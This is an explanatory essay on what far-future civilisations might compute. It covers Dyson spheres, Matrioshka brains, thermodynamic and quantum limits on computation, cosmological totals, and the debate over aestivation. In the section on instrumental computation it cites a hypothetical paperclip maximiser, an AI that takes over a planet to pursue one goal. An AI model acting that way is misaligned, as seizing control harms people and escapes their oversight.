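# What far-future civilisations might compute, and whether anyone would recognise it as computation

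## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

Far-future computation is the information processing that a civilisation might carry out if it lasted for millions or billions of years and controlled the matter and energy of many stars. Physics limits how much processing a given supply of matter and energy can support, but any account of what such a civilisation would want is speculative. People also disagree about which physical processes are computations, an old problem in philosophy. Olson (2020) notes in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* that decades of searches, from nearby stars out to nearby galaxies, have found no sign of extraterrestrial intelligence. Everything written on the subject therefore extrapolates from known physics and from the behaviour of life on one planet.

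### Who would be computing, and with what

Much depends on whether a civilisation acts as one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, able to block any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. His examples in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, and a moral code that everyone follows because enforcement makes it in their interest. A singleton can be diverse internally, as a liberal state is. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

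An expanded civilisation has settled many star systems, whether under a single authority or many, possibly rival, authorities. A singleton need not be expanded, since it might never leave its home planet. Olson points out that staying at home requires everybody's agreement, while expansion requires only one party to launch one fast spacecraft that can copy itself. If such craft are feasible, a civilisation could spread even if most of its members had no interest in doing so, unless something like a singleton stopped the launch.

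The supplies of matter and energy are very large but finite, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything sent from here ever to catch them. The reachable universe is the matter and energy that probes sent from one place could still reach before the expansion carries it away. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, or about one in thirty of the roughly 6 × 10²² stars in the observable universe. Probes would travel more slowly than light and reach fewer.

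As a rough estimate, those stars would hold about 4 × 10⁵¹ kilograms of matter if each had the mass of the Sun, which is a generous assumption. The average star gives off only about a twentieth as much blue light as the Sun. If that ratio held for all their light, their total output would be about 10²⁰ times the Sun's, or 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts.

The supply also shrinks with delay. According to *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018), every star outside the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, will be out of reach by the time the universe is ten times its present age. Starting early may take little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to begin settling the whole reachable universe. They assumed a self-copying payload of 30 grams and a society that can automate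 any task it can perform.

Gathering the matter in one place would consume far more resources. In one calculation in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a civilisation that did this would end up with 35 per cent of the mass within its reach, having used the rest to move it. That amount falls about a hundredfold if diffuse gas and dark matter cannot serve as fuel. According to *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, if the acceleration of cosmic expansion comes from a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space, then the energy and information available to any civilisation are finite however long it waits.

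### A working definition of computation

Computation is the rule-governed change of states that stand for something. The beads on an abacus stand for numbers, and moving them by the rules of addition leaves beads that stand for the sum. This definition is provisional and will be tested later, mainly because of the words "stand for". Sandberg (1999) ran into the same difficulty in an early study of very large computers, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. He described information processing as the storage, modification and transmission of meaningful patterns in a physical system, but conceded that what counts as meaningful depends on the observer or user. He then set meaning aside and required only that the system could turn any stored pattern into any other with high reliability. That requirement works well for estimating capacity, but it is less help in deciding whether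 an unfamiliar object computes.

An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as flipping a bit (the smallest unit of information, with two possible values). Operations differ in whether the earlier state can be worked out from the result. If someone flips a light switch, anyone who sees its new position knows the old one. If they instead push the switch to "off" whatever its position, nobody can tell from the switch alone whether the light had been on. The push is an irreversible operation because it destroys information, and under the laws of physics, it must release some heat. A reversible computation uses only steps that the machine could retrace, typically because it keeps intermediate results, and there is no minimum amount of heat that these steps must release.

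In principle, a civilisation short of energy could go on calculating for a very long time by limiting what it erases. Sandberg noted that even a reversible computer has limits, since it must correct its errors and take in information from outside. The heat released by erasing information also matters because a distant astronomer might see it.

### From habitats to computers

Science fiction writers in the 1930s imagined civilisations rebuilding their planetary systems for energy, according to *Scientific American*'s *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*. The scientific literature begins with the physicist Freeman Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, published in *Science* in 1960. Dyson reasoned that growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply population and industry by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. A species growing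 at that rate would outgrow its planet. It could take Jupiter apart, using as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years, and spread the material around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance to form a shell 2 to 3 metres thick. The shell would absorb the Sun's light and re-emit the energy as infrared radiation at a wavelength of around 10 microns, which Dyson proposed that astronomers look for.

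Dyson was describing a place to live. His report doesn't mention computers, and its argument is based on population pressure. The idea appealed to astronomers because even a civilisation that made no attempt to communicate would still give off heat. Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) quotes a 2008 interview in which Dyson called the sphere "a little joke". Later writers often picture a Dyson swarm instead, made up of many separate orbiting structures that together intercept some or much of a star's light.

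By 1966 Dyson had dropped the appeal to population. In a passage that Wright (2023) quotes in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, he declined to discuss motives, arguing that one technological society in a million might feel driven to build anything that physics allows. That is reasonable for an astronomer, who needs only one builder to make a search worthwhile, but it doesn't tell us what a typical civilisation would do.

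The step from habitat to computer came in the 1990s, in large part on the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would remake human life. Members already talked of "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet. In July 1999 one member, Robert Bradbury, announced that the idea was obsolete. He explained in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999) that an object the size of Jupiter could not use all the power of a star without melting. He proposed a "Matrioshka brain", named after the Russian nesting dolls, with many layers of computing material around a star. The innermost and hottest layer would run on starlight, and each layer further out would run on the waste heat of the layer inside it. Bradbury thought that this design could use 80 to 90 per cent of a star's energy, while a single layer might use 30 per cent, and that it would have at least a thousand trillion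 times the thinking capacity of the whole human population.

His message doesn't show how he got these numbers, and the longer manuscript he circulated, *Matrioshka Brains*, states on its first page that it has not been peer reviewed. Wright worked through the thermodynamics and found that nesting the spheres has little or no advantage for computing. He concluded that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot sphere close to the star. His analysis still allows for a computer that runs on the whole output of a star.

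Sandberg's study followed in December 1999. He treated the problem as one of physical limits that apply to intelligent beings whatever their motives or culture: how densely a machine can store information, how fast its parts can switch, how long signals take to cross it, and how it gets energy in and heat out. Spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool but increases signal delays. Gravity also limits its size. A solid ball of diamond would begin to collapse at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, somewhat larger than the Earth, although a less dense structure could be bigger.

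### The exchange of September 1999

On 17 September 1999, discussion on the same list came to focus on what all this computing would be for. The economist Robin Hanson had cited a survey of about a hundred nearby stars, in which none re-radiated as much as 1 per cent of its light in the infrared. He asked why advanced aliens, if they exist, let so much useful starlight go to waste.

Bradbury (1999), in the thread *Dyson shells are possible*, replied that one has to ask whether the "currency" of an advanced civilisation is matter, energy or computational throughput, the amount of calculation it does in a given time. Settling a second star doubles the hardware, but signals take years to pass between the two stars, so the civilisation gains little useful throughput. On this view, advanced beings would develop one star as fully as possible and have only weak reasons to travel.

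Hanson doubted both claims. He answered that almost no creature alive today values throughput alone, so there is little reason to expect creatures that do to dominate the future. He also argued that some problems might be so hard that the quickest way to solve them would be to send out probes and turn the universe into computers. Bradbury appealed to natural selection, arguing that over long enough periods, accidents on a galactic scale will eliminate any civilisation that cannot foresee and avoid them, and that foresight requires computing. He added that few problems can be divided into parts that don't need constant communication between them.

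In his next message, *What Do Advanced Aliens Want?* (1999), Hanson wrote that Bradbury was describing computation valued "as an intermediate good, not as an end good". A civilisation could build enormous computers to keep itself safe but ultimately care about something else, just as people today welcome better technology without making it their purpose in life. Hanson added that he found it easier to argue that selection favours those who spread through space. Bradbury conceded that he had only a "gut feeling" that few problems can be divided, and asked what would be left to compute once survival was assured.

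Three days later Hanson questioned whether a civilisation had to choose between dense local computing and expansion. If launching a probe takes less than 0.1 per cent of a developed system's resources, and a billion systems are available, the civilisation could have a billion computers, each slightly smaller than the one it would otherwise have had.

Hanson had the stronger argument. Bradbury's selection argument gives a fair reason to expect long-lived civilisations to compute a great deal, but it doesn't show that they want nothing else. Bradbury's point about delays is sound for a calculation whose parts must keep exchanging data, but it has much less force where each star's computers serve their own inhabitants and don't depend on other stars. Hanson's rival claim about selection had more support than he gave in his message. He had already written a paper on evolutionary strategies for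 settling the stars, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), and Bostrom reports that Hanson's model predicts a colonisation race that would burn up shared resources without a singleton. The two were still arguing in July 2003, when Hanson accused Bradbury of projecting his own wishes onto advanced life. He maintained that evolution will favour whoever leaves the most descendants unless someone gains unified control over the universe. Such control would amount to a singleton, and this exception is why a civilisation's structure matters to what it computes.

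Hanson's remark leads to a distinction that matters throughout the subject, between instrumental and terminal computation. Instrumental computation is done to achieve something else, such as safety or knowledge. Terminal computation is valued for itself or for what it constitutes. If a mind can run on a computer, then running that mind is a life, and somebody may value it as one. The same calculation can be both, as when a digital scientist enjoys the work. The balance between the two could also be badly wrong. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a technologically advanced and highly complex society in which competition has eliminated every conscious being. Its machines would continue to do instrumental work, but nobody would exist to benefit from it.

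### Could, would, and recognised

Writers on the subject often conflate what a civilisation could compute, what it would compute, and whether anyone would recognise the activity as computing. Within a single day, Bradbury moved from claiming that a star-sized computer is possible to claiming that all long-lived advanced civilisations build one and so hide their stars. He also observed that 90 per cent of the galaxy's mass is unseen, and that the instruments of the time could barely detect cool infrared sources more than a few light years away, so such computers could be common and still go unnoticed. Each step needs its own evidence. Physics can put a ceiling on what a civilisation could compute, but it is little help in predicting what one would compute, which depends on motives, competition and who is in charge.

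Recognising computation is both a philosophical and an astronomical problem. If meaning depends on the user, as Sandberg allowed, an outsider who knows every physical fact about an object might still be unsure whether it computes anything. The hardware also may not resemble a machine. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a working paper by Laughlin and colleagues on a civilisation that computes with the dusty wind streaming from a dying star. Such a wind would have an observable signature, but old stars also shed dust naturally, and an astronomer who noticed something odd about one would still have to work out that its dust was computing.

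## How much could be computed, and when would it best be done?

The energy in a computer limits how fast it can change state, and its energy and size together limit how much it can store. The temperature of its surroundings determines the minimum heat it must give off to erase a bit. Published estimates of the total a civilisation could compute range from about 10⁸⁵ to about 10¹²⁰, mainly because they are based on different physical limits at different temperatures.

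### Speed

A bit that flips from 0 to 1 must move between two orthogonal quantum states, which are states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. The shortest time a system needs to make this move limits how fast it can compute. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this time depends on the system's average energy E, measured from the lowest energy it can have.

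Their proof is short. Any quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies Eₙ, and the phase of each component turns like a clock hand at a rate proportional to its energy. If pₙ is the weight of component n, h is Planck's constant and ħ is h/2π, the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ).

The two states are orthogonal when S(t) = 0. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component shows that the real part of S is at least 1 − 4Et/h plus a multiple of the imaginary part. Both parts are zero when the states are orthogonal, so 4Et/h must be at least 1. Changing from one state to an orthogonal one therefore takes at least h/4E, which limits the rate to 4E/h changes a second.

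An equal combination of states with energies zero and 2E reaches this rate, but it only alternates between two states. For a long sequence of states that are all different, Margolus and Levitin found a maximum of 2E/h, half as fast. At that rate, each extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies the few systems that reach the limit exactly and finds that their states must take a very restricted form.

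The physicist Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the bound to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. Its energy, by E = mc², is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more logic gates doesn't change the total, because each gate then runs proportionally slower. The figure assumes that all this energy drives the laptop's logic, but in a real computer almost all of it remains as the mass of the particles. Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if each of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei held one bit and flipped 10¹⁵ times a second. This second figure is a more useful guide to what engineers might one day approach.

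Physicists have since disputed whether 4E/h is a limit on computing. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described quantum systems whose computational clock speed can grow without bound relative to their energy. He argued that energy limits speed only in combination with other assumptions, such as limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals travel. Lloyd's litre of matter has a finite size and obeys the speed of light, so Jordan's result weakens Lloyd's derivation more than his figure. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits from gravity that are a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for parallel computing and a billion times tighter for serial computing, where each step must wait for the last, but its limits for the machine made of ordinary matter are close to Lloyd's.

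### Storage, and black holes as computers

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits the information in a region of radius R that contains energy E:

bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2).

For a kilogram in a litre this comes to about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for his laptop is far lower, about 2 × 10³¹ bits. He reached it by counting the distinguishable states of a litre of radiation with the same energy. That radiation would be at nearly 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compared the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

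Black holes reach the Bekenstein bound exactly, but the bound shrinks with the radius, so a small black hole can store relatively little. A kilogram compressed into one would have a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres and hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. A black hole's capacity grows with the square of its mass, so one with the mass of the Sun would hold about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits.

Lloyd also described how a black hole might compute. An engineer would form it from matter arranged to encode a problem, let the physics at its surface process the information, and read the answer from the Hawking radiation, which a black hole gives off as it evaporates. This works only if information that falls in eventually comes out in altered form, and a full account would need a quantum theory of gravity that doesn't yet exist. A one-kilogram hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most about 10³² operations.

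Gia Dvali and Zaza Osmanov argue that black holes are the most efficient stores of quantum information, and that every sufficiently advanced civilisation will therefore eventually use them in its quantum computers. Storage efficiency is weak support for such a general prediction, because a civilisation also needs to write to its memory, read from it and correct errors in it, and nobody knows how to do any of these things with a black hole.

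### The cost of erasing

The Landauer limit follows from the fact that, under the microscopic laws of physics, two different pasts never lead to exactly the same present. When a machine erases a bit, a record of the old value must therefore remain somewhere. If it goes into another bit, the machine has only moved the information. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, entropy (roughly, disorder) rises by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T, this releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

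At 300 K, about room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a civilisation that collected all of it could power up to about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. At 10 K the minimum energy per erasure is a thirtieth as much, so the same power would allow up to about 4 × 10⁴⁸ erasures a second.

The colder machine has to be much larger because cold surfaces radiate little heat. At 300 K a square metre radiates about 460 watts, so a sphere could shed the Sun's whole output with a radius of 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 10 K the radius would have to be 900 times larger, and light would take about 18 days to cross the sphere. That delay outweighs the thirtyfold gain for a calculation whose parts must keep exchanging data, which was Bradbury's worry about distant stars, but it matters little if the work divides into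 independent pieces.

The speed limit concerns the energy a machine needs to change state quickly, which it can keep and reuse. The Landauer limit concerns the energy it loses as heat when it erases information. At Lloyd's rate, the Sun's mass would allow about 10⁸¹ operations a second, while its light could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at room temperature. Whether a civilisation can compute at a rate between these two depends on how little it needs to erase.

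### What a reversible machine still pays for

Estimates based on the Landauer limit usually assume that every operation erases a bit. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that no computation requires this. A machine can copy out its answer and then run its steps backwards to its starting state. Only setting the input and writing the output must release a minimum amount of heat, although the procedure needs more memory and more steps.

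Real machines also make errors. An error-correcting code can find a flipped bit, but the record of the error occupies memory, and the machine must eventually erase it. If errors occur at ε bits a second, removing them takes at least εkT ln 2 watts. Lloyd calculated that his laptop, which can shed heat only through its small surface, would overheat if it made more than about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that rate, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. He concluded that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

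A slower and colder machine can make very few errors. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* considers two ways a stored bit can flip by accident. Heat can knock it over the energy barrier that separates 0 from 1, which becomes exponentially rarer as the temperature falls. The bit can also tunnel through the barrier, a quantum effect that persists in the cold but is rarer for heavier bits. A supercluster of galaxies might hold about 10⁶⁹ bits heavy enough to make tunnelling extremely rare. The machine would still need some repairs, since even solid matter flows like a liquid over about 10⁶⁵ years.

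Friction also uses energy. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) points out that driving a reversible computer forward at a finite speed creates entropy, and that the amount per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. Slower steps also allow more time for errors to build up. The total energy used by a step lasting τ seconds therefore has the form a/τ + bτ, where a measures friction and b the error rate, and is lowest when τ = √(a/b). A civilisation whose scarcest resource was energy would do best to compute at this speed, well below the fastest possible one. Its total number of operations would be finite but could be far higher than the Landauer limit suggests for a machine that erases at every step.

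### Totals for the universe

The largest published totals come from applying these limits to the whole observable universe. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the big bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits. He multiplied the energy of all the matter within the horizon (the greatest distance from which information could have arrived) by the age of the universe and applied the speed limit. The result is roughly (t/t_P)², where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important. If gravity can also store information, the number of bits rises to about 10¹²⁰ as well. For comparison, Lloyd's deliberately high estimate for all the computers built by about 2001 was on the order of 10³¹ operations.

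He presented his figures as an upper limit on what any computer made from all that matter could have done, and as a lower limit on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. He said they could also be read as the number of operations the universe itself has performed as a computer, but called this reading more controversial. Whether the third reading is right depends on what makes a physical process a computation.

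Lloyd's total covers only the past and includes matter that nobody could ever gather. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the cosmologists Krauss and Starkman asked how much information a civilisation could process in one place over the whole future. They imagined self-copying machines spreading outward at almost the speed of light, turning the matter they meet into radiation and beaming it home. Because the universe is expanding, a beam can return only if it starts within half the distance to the horizon, a region with an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion also stretches the light, leaving on average about an eighth of its energy. The civilisation therefore receives about a sixty-fourth of the energy now inside the horizon. They put this at about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, and a correction for the matter that their simplest model leaves out would roughly double it.

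They then divided this energy by the minimum needed to erase one bit. If a cosmological constant drives the acceleration, the horizon gives off very faint radiation at a fixed temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. No system can stay colder than that without using energy for refrigeration. At this temperature, the collected energy is enough to process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Computing at distant sites and sending home only the results would yield about a sixth as much, because each machine has a limited time before it loses contact. If the acceleration grew with time, the limit would be much lower and computing early would be better.

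Krauss and Starkman remarked that their total is comparable to Lloyd's. This is less surprising given that their formula, apart from a numerical factor, is 1/(H t_P)², where H is the rate of cosmic expansion, and 1/H is close to the present age of the universe. Lloyd's total counts changes of state, which a reversible machine could make without losing energy, whereas theirs counts bits processed at the Landauer minimum energy per bit. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* gives a third figure, about 10¹²² bits, for the information associated with the horizon. Krauss and Starkman emphasised that a civilisation could process significantly less than that.

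Bostrom's best-known estimate, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is far smaller, at about 10⁸⁵ operations for the reachable universe. He assumed that settlers surround each reachable star with collectors and run irreversible computers near the Landauer limit. Each star would then support about 10⁴⁷ operations a second, and about 10²⁰ stars shining for some 10¹⁸ seconds give the total. He treated the result as a lower bound, which colder or reversible machines could exceed.

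The gap between 10⁸⁵ and 10¹²⁰ comes almost entirely from temperature. A room-temperature machine uses about 10³² times as much energy for each erasure as one at the temperature of the horizon. The remaining factor of roughly a thousand is mainly because stars turn less than a thousandth of their mass into light, while Krauss and Starkman's machines convert all the matter they find. Both assumptions are doubtful, because nobody has a way to convert bulk matter completely into usable energy, and a computer at 10⁻³⁰ K raises other problems. Bostrom's figure requires much less unfamiliar physics, and it is the better guide to what a civilisation could do while the stars still shine.

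The supply of matter also depends on how fast the settlers travel. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* estimates that probes moving at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms, and probes at 99 per cent of light speed about 2 × 10⁵² kilograms. Around 85 per cent of this mass is dark matter, which might serve as fuel but probably couldn't be made into computer parts. Stars make up less than 1 per cent.

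### Dyson's slow thinkers

Erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling, so a civilisation that waits might get more computation from the same energy. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could use this to continue for ever on a finite supply of energy.

Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on structure rather than on any particular material, so life could move into whatever form suited a cold universe. He also assumed a scaling law, under which a creature copied state by state into a form adapted to half the temperature would feel exactly the same but live half as fast. Experienced time then depends on temperature as well as on clock time. Dyson used Q for the information a creature must process in one moment of consciousness, and estimated it at about 10²³ bits for a person and 10³³ bits for humanity. Under the scaling law,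 a creature at temperature θ uses energy at a rate proportional to Qθ². One factor of θ arises because each bit needs less energy at lower temperatures, and the other because life runs more slowly. Each moment of experience therefore takes energy in proportion to θ.

Slowing down isn't enough on its own, because below a certain temperature a body can't get rid of its own heat. Dyson showed that as the temperature θ falls, the power a body can radiate falls at least as fast as θ³, while the heat it produces falls only as θ². He proposed hibernation, in which the society would think for a fraction g of the time but radiate heat all the time. If g shrinks in proportion to θ, and θ falls with time as t^(−α), then the rate of experience, proportional to gθ, falls as t^(−2α), and total experience grows without limit if α is below 1/2. The rate of energy use, proportional to gθ², falls as t^(−3α),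 and the total energy used stays finite if α is above 1/3. With Dyson's choice of α = 3/8, a society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, a few hours of the Sun's output.

A finite number of atoms can hold only a finite digital record, so Dyson suggested analogue memory, such as the angle between two receding stars, which later generations could measure to more and more decimal places.

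Dyson's calculations depend on the sky cooling towards absolute zero. In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and the following year Krauss and Starkman explained in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* why his scheme fails in such a universe. The cosmic horizon gives off radiation at a fixed temperature, and a radiator in contact with that radiation can't stay colder than it. Each moment of experience therefore needs a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of moments. A society with Dyson's Q of 10³³ bits and the 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules that the pair later calculated could still have up to about 10⁸⁷ moments of roughly a second each.

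They also argued that Dyson's scheme would fail in any universe that expands for ever. Hibernation needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break, perhaps during hibernation. A thinker with finite memory must erase old records to make room for new ones, and a finite system can't keep dropping to lower energy states for ever. These arguments depend more on what one thinks a mind requires. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which cites Dyson's later writing, the scheme doesn't work if the acceleration continues, but Dyson replied that an analogue form of life could escape the more general objections. Observations favour acceleration, so the main argument against the scheme is the one from the horizon's temperature.

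### The case for sleeping until the universe is cold

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković asked how a civilisation could do the most computing with finite resources, rather than how it could live forever. They proposed aestivation, which means lying dormant until the universe is colder. They suggested this could explain why astronomers see no aliens, because old civilisations may have spread, secured their resources and become dormant.

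The leftover radiation from the big bang now has a temperature of just under 3 K and is cooling exponentially. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below the temperature of the horizon's radiation, and the sky will get no colder. One joule will then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this reckoning, converting the mass of the Earth to energy and using it then would allow more computing than burning the whole observable universe now. A civilisation that slept until then wouldn't experience the delay, and because the temperature stops falling, it would have a reason to wake up instead of postponing for ever. The horizon's faint radiation is permanent, so the civilisation would also never lose thermal contact with its surroundings. Krauss and Starkman had raised that loss of contact as a problem for other kinds of universe.

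The paper's own calculations show that the full gain of 10³⁰ is out of reach in practice. Running a computer heats it, and once that heat dominates, the computer's temperature rises as the fourth root of the power it uses. A civilisation that uses its energy faster can therefore erase fewer bits in total. Even a civilisation that filled a supercluster and used only one watt would be at 3 × 10⁻¹¹ K, far above the final temperature of the sky. Near 10⁻³⁰ K, it would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit.

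In the paper's more realistic plan, the civilisation works at 10⁻⁸ K, which the sky will reach in about 270 billion years. Below this temperature, most errors come from tunnelling, which further cooling does little to prevent. The civilisation would use about 10¹⁰ watts, as much as a large power station, and perform about 10⁹³ erasures over about 10⁴⁴ years. The gain over working at today's 3 K is a factor of about 300 million. The schedule assumes that protons last the full 10⁴⁴ years, but the paper's lower limit on their lifetime is about 10³⁴ years.

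The plan also requires everybody to agree to wait, so the civilisation must be close to a singleton. It must be able to defend its territory while largely inactive, and care enough about the very distant future to give up computing now.

### Why waiting might gain nothing

Bennett and colleagues accept that erasing information takes less energy when the heat goes into a colder sky, but they deny that the heat has to go there. They argue that the basic resource for erasure is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information at any time and at any temperature.

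A simple case shows how this works. Take a kilogram of water at 350 K and another at 290 K. An engine running on the flow of heat between them can drive a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting entropy into the colder water. It can continue until both are at 320 K. If each body has heat capacity C and they start at temperatures T₁ and T₂, the number of bits erased is at most

N = (C/k ln 2) × ln[(T₁ + T₂)²/4T₁T₂].

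For the water this is about 4 × 10²⁴ bits. The formula doesn't include the temperature of the sky. All the energy is still in the water afterwards, so if the civilisation can keep the water well insulated, it can compute now and still use that energy later against a colder sky.

The universe is full of such differences, including hot stars, cold gas, and unburned nuclear fuel. According to Bennett and colleagues, Sandberg's group implicitly assumed a store that can supply energy but can't absorb entropy, so the entropy from every erased bit has to be sent into the sky. They reproduced the advantage of waiting in a model with such a store, but argued that real matter doesn't behave that way. They report that Sandberg confirmed that their summary of his argument was fair, although this doesn't mean he accepted the criticism.

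In their analysis, waiting begins to pay only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. If what remains is a uniform store at temperature T_R under a sky at temperature T, and β is the ratio T_R/T, the store can pay for

N = (C/k ln 2) × (β − 1 − ln β)

erasures. Patience matters a great deal at this stage. If the sky cools to a thousandth of the store's temperature before the civilisation acts, the last bracket is about 992. If the civilisation instead uses the difference every time the sky cools by 1 per cent, the brackets add up to only about 0.03 over the same fall. Even then it has an alternative to sleeping, as long as some matter remains unclaimed. It could build an insulated box, trap some of today's radiation inside, and use the box as another store when the temperatures differ. The cooling sky is thus an extra reason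 to expand.

Bennett and colleagues have the stronger argument on the thermodynamics. Their opponents' paper even lends them some support, noting that the largest black holes are far colder than the present sky and might serve as places to put heat. A black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K and will stay colder than the sky for another 520 billion years. A civilisation near one would already have the kind of cold it was supposed to wait for, although recovering the energy it put into the hole would be difficult.

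Bennett and colleagues nevertheless describe an ideal machine, which has to run reversibly, contain its waste heat and insulate its stores for an extremely long time. A Dyson swarm that radiates into space does none of this. It releases entropy into the sky now, when doing so takes more energy than it would in a colder future, and they agree that this sacrifices a possible later gain. A civilisation limited to such machines would still have a reason to wait. They also warn that both sides crudely treat the sky as an infinite heat bath with a falling temperature. The real radiation thins out as space expands, and they doubt that the advantage of waiting would necessarily survive a more realistic model.

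### What is lost in the meantime

In either account, the biggest drawback of waiting is cosmic expansion. Within about 100 to 120 billion years, expansion will isolate each group of galaxies that gravity holds together from the rest. This will happen well before the sky cools to even 10⁻⁸ K, so a civilisation that wants distant matter has to collect it before waiting for the sky to cool. Sandberg and his co-authors estimated that a civilisation could gather 35 per cent of the reachable mass, or 7.7 per cent after allowing for settlers' travel time. Even so, a supercluster could end up with up to a few thousand times its original mass.

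Other losses occur inside galaxies. About 2.5 per cent of the matter that goes into new stars ends up in black holes, where it is hard to recover. Winds from newly formed stars blow some gas out of galaxies, although large galaxies probably keep most of theirs. Collisions between galaxies fling out gas and stars, and preventing one collision could use up nearly all of a galaxy's ordinary matter if dark matter can't serve as fuel. Over about 10¹⁹ years, chance encounters between stars will eject most of them from their galaxies, but a civilisation following this plan would have woken long before then.

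How much a civilisation loses by letting the stars burn depends on whether energy or negentropy limits what it can compute. Sandberg and his co-authors treated mass as the store of energy. Because a typical star loses only about 0.07 per cent of its mass as light over its lifetime, they concluded that a sleeping civilisation could leave the stars alone. If negentropy is the limit, the loss is serious, because starlight escaping into an empty sky permanently uses up one of the largest temperature differences in nature. To save its resources, a civilisation would then have to collect that light or put the stars out before it went to sleep.

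## What would it compute as a means to other ends?

A civilisation that could perform 10⁸⁵ operations might have no use for most of them. Instrumental computation is valuable only for what it contributes to other goals, and that contribution may shrink long before the stars burn out. Still, some computation seems useful for almost any goal. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. Tomasik argues that a maximiser intelligent enough to take over a planet would also have reason to do science, design equipment, and run a large workforce of robots to maintain its factories, mines and energy collectors.

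### Upkeep

A far-future civilisation would need some computation to maintain machines as they wear out and to correct stored bits that flip by accident. If it had a Dyson swarm, it would also have to keep the collectors from hitting one another. This work would last as long as the machinery does, but it need not take up much of the computer's capacity.

The simplest way to protect a bit is to keep several copies and take a majority vote at regular intervals. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between votes. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10¹² votes. With 45 copies, the chance of a wrong result is about 4 × 10⁻¹²⁶, so a failure would be unlikely even in 10¹²⁰ votes. Better codes give the same protection with fewer spare bits. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, and a design fault or a deliberate attack could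 corrupt all of them together. Even so, upkeep grows roughly in proportion to what a civilisation maintains, and it is no reason to build a larger computer.

### Science and engineering

A civilisation needs science to know which dangers it faces and which machines it can build. If nature has a limited number of basic laws, research into them could one day be finished, but engineering has no such end. An object with 100 parts and ten options for each part has 10¹⁰⁰ possible designs, so even 10⁸⁵ operations would not be enough to test them all.

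But engineers can find good designs without testing them all. If they tried designs at random, the chance that the next design would beat every earlier one after n trials would be 1/(n + 1). Over 10⁸⁵ trials they could expect about 196 improvements, half of them in about the first 10⁴² trials. Real engineers learn from their failures, so they would reach good designs much sooner and have less left to gain.

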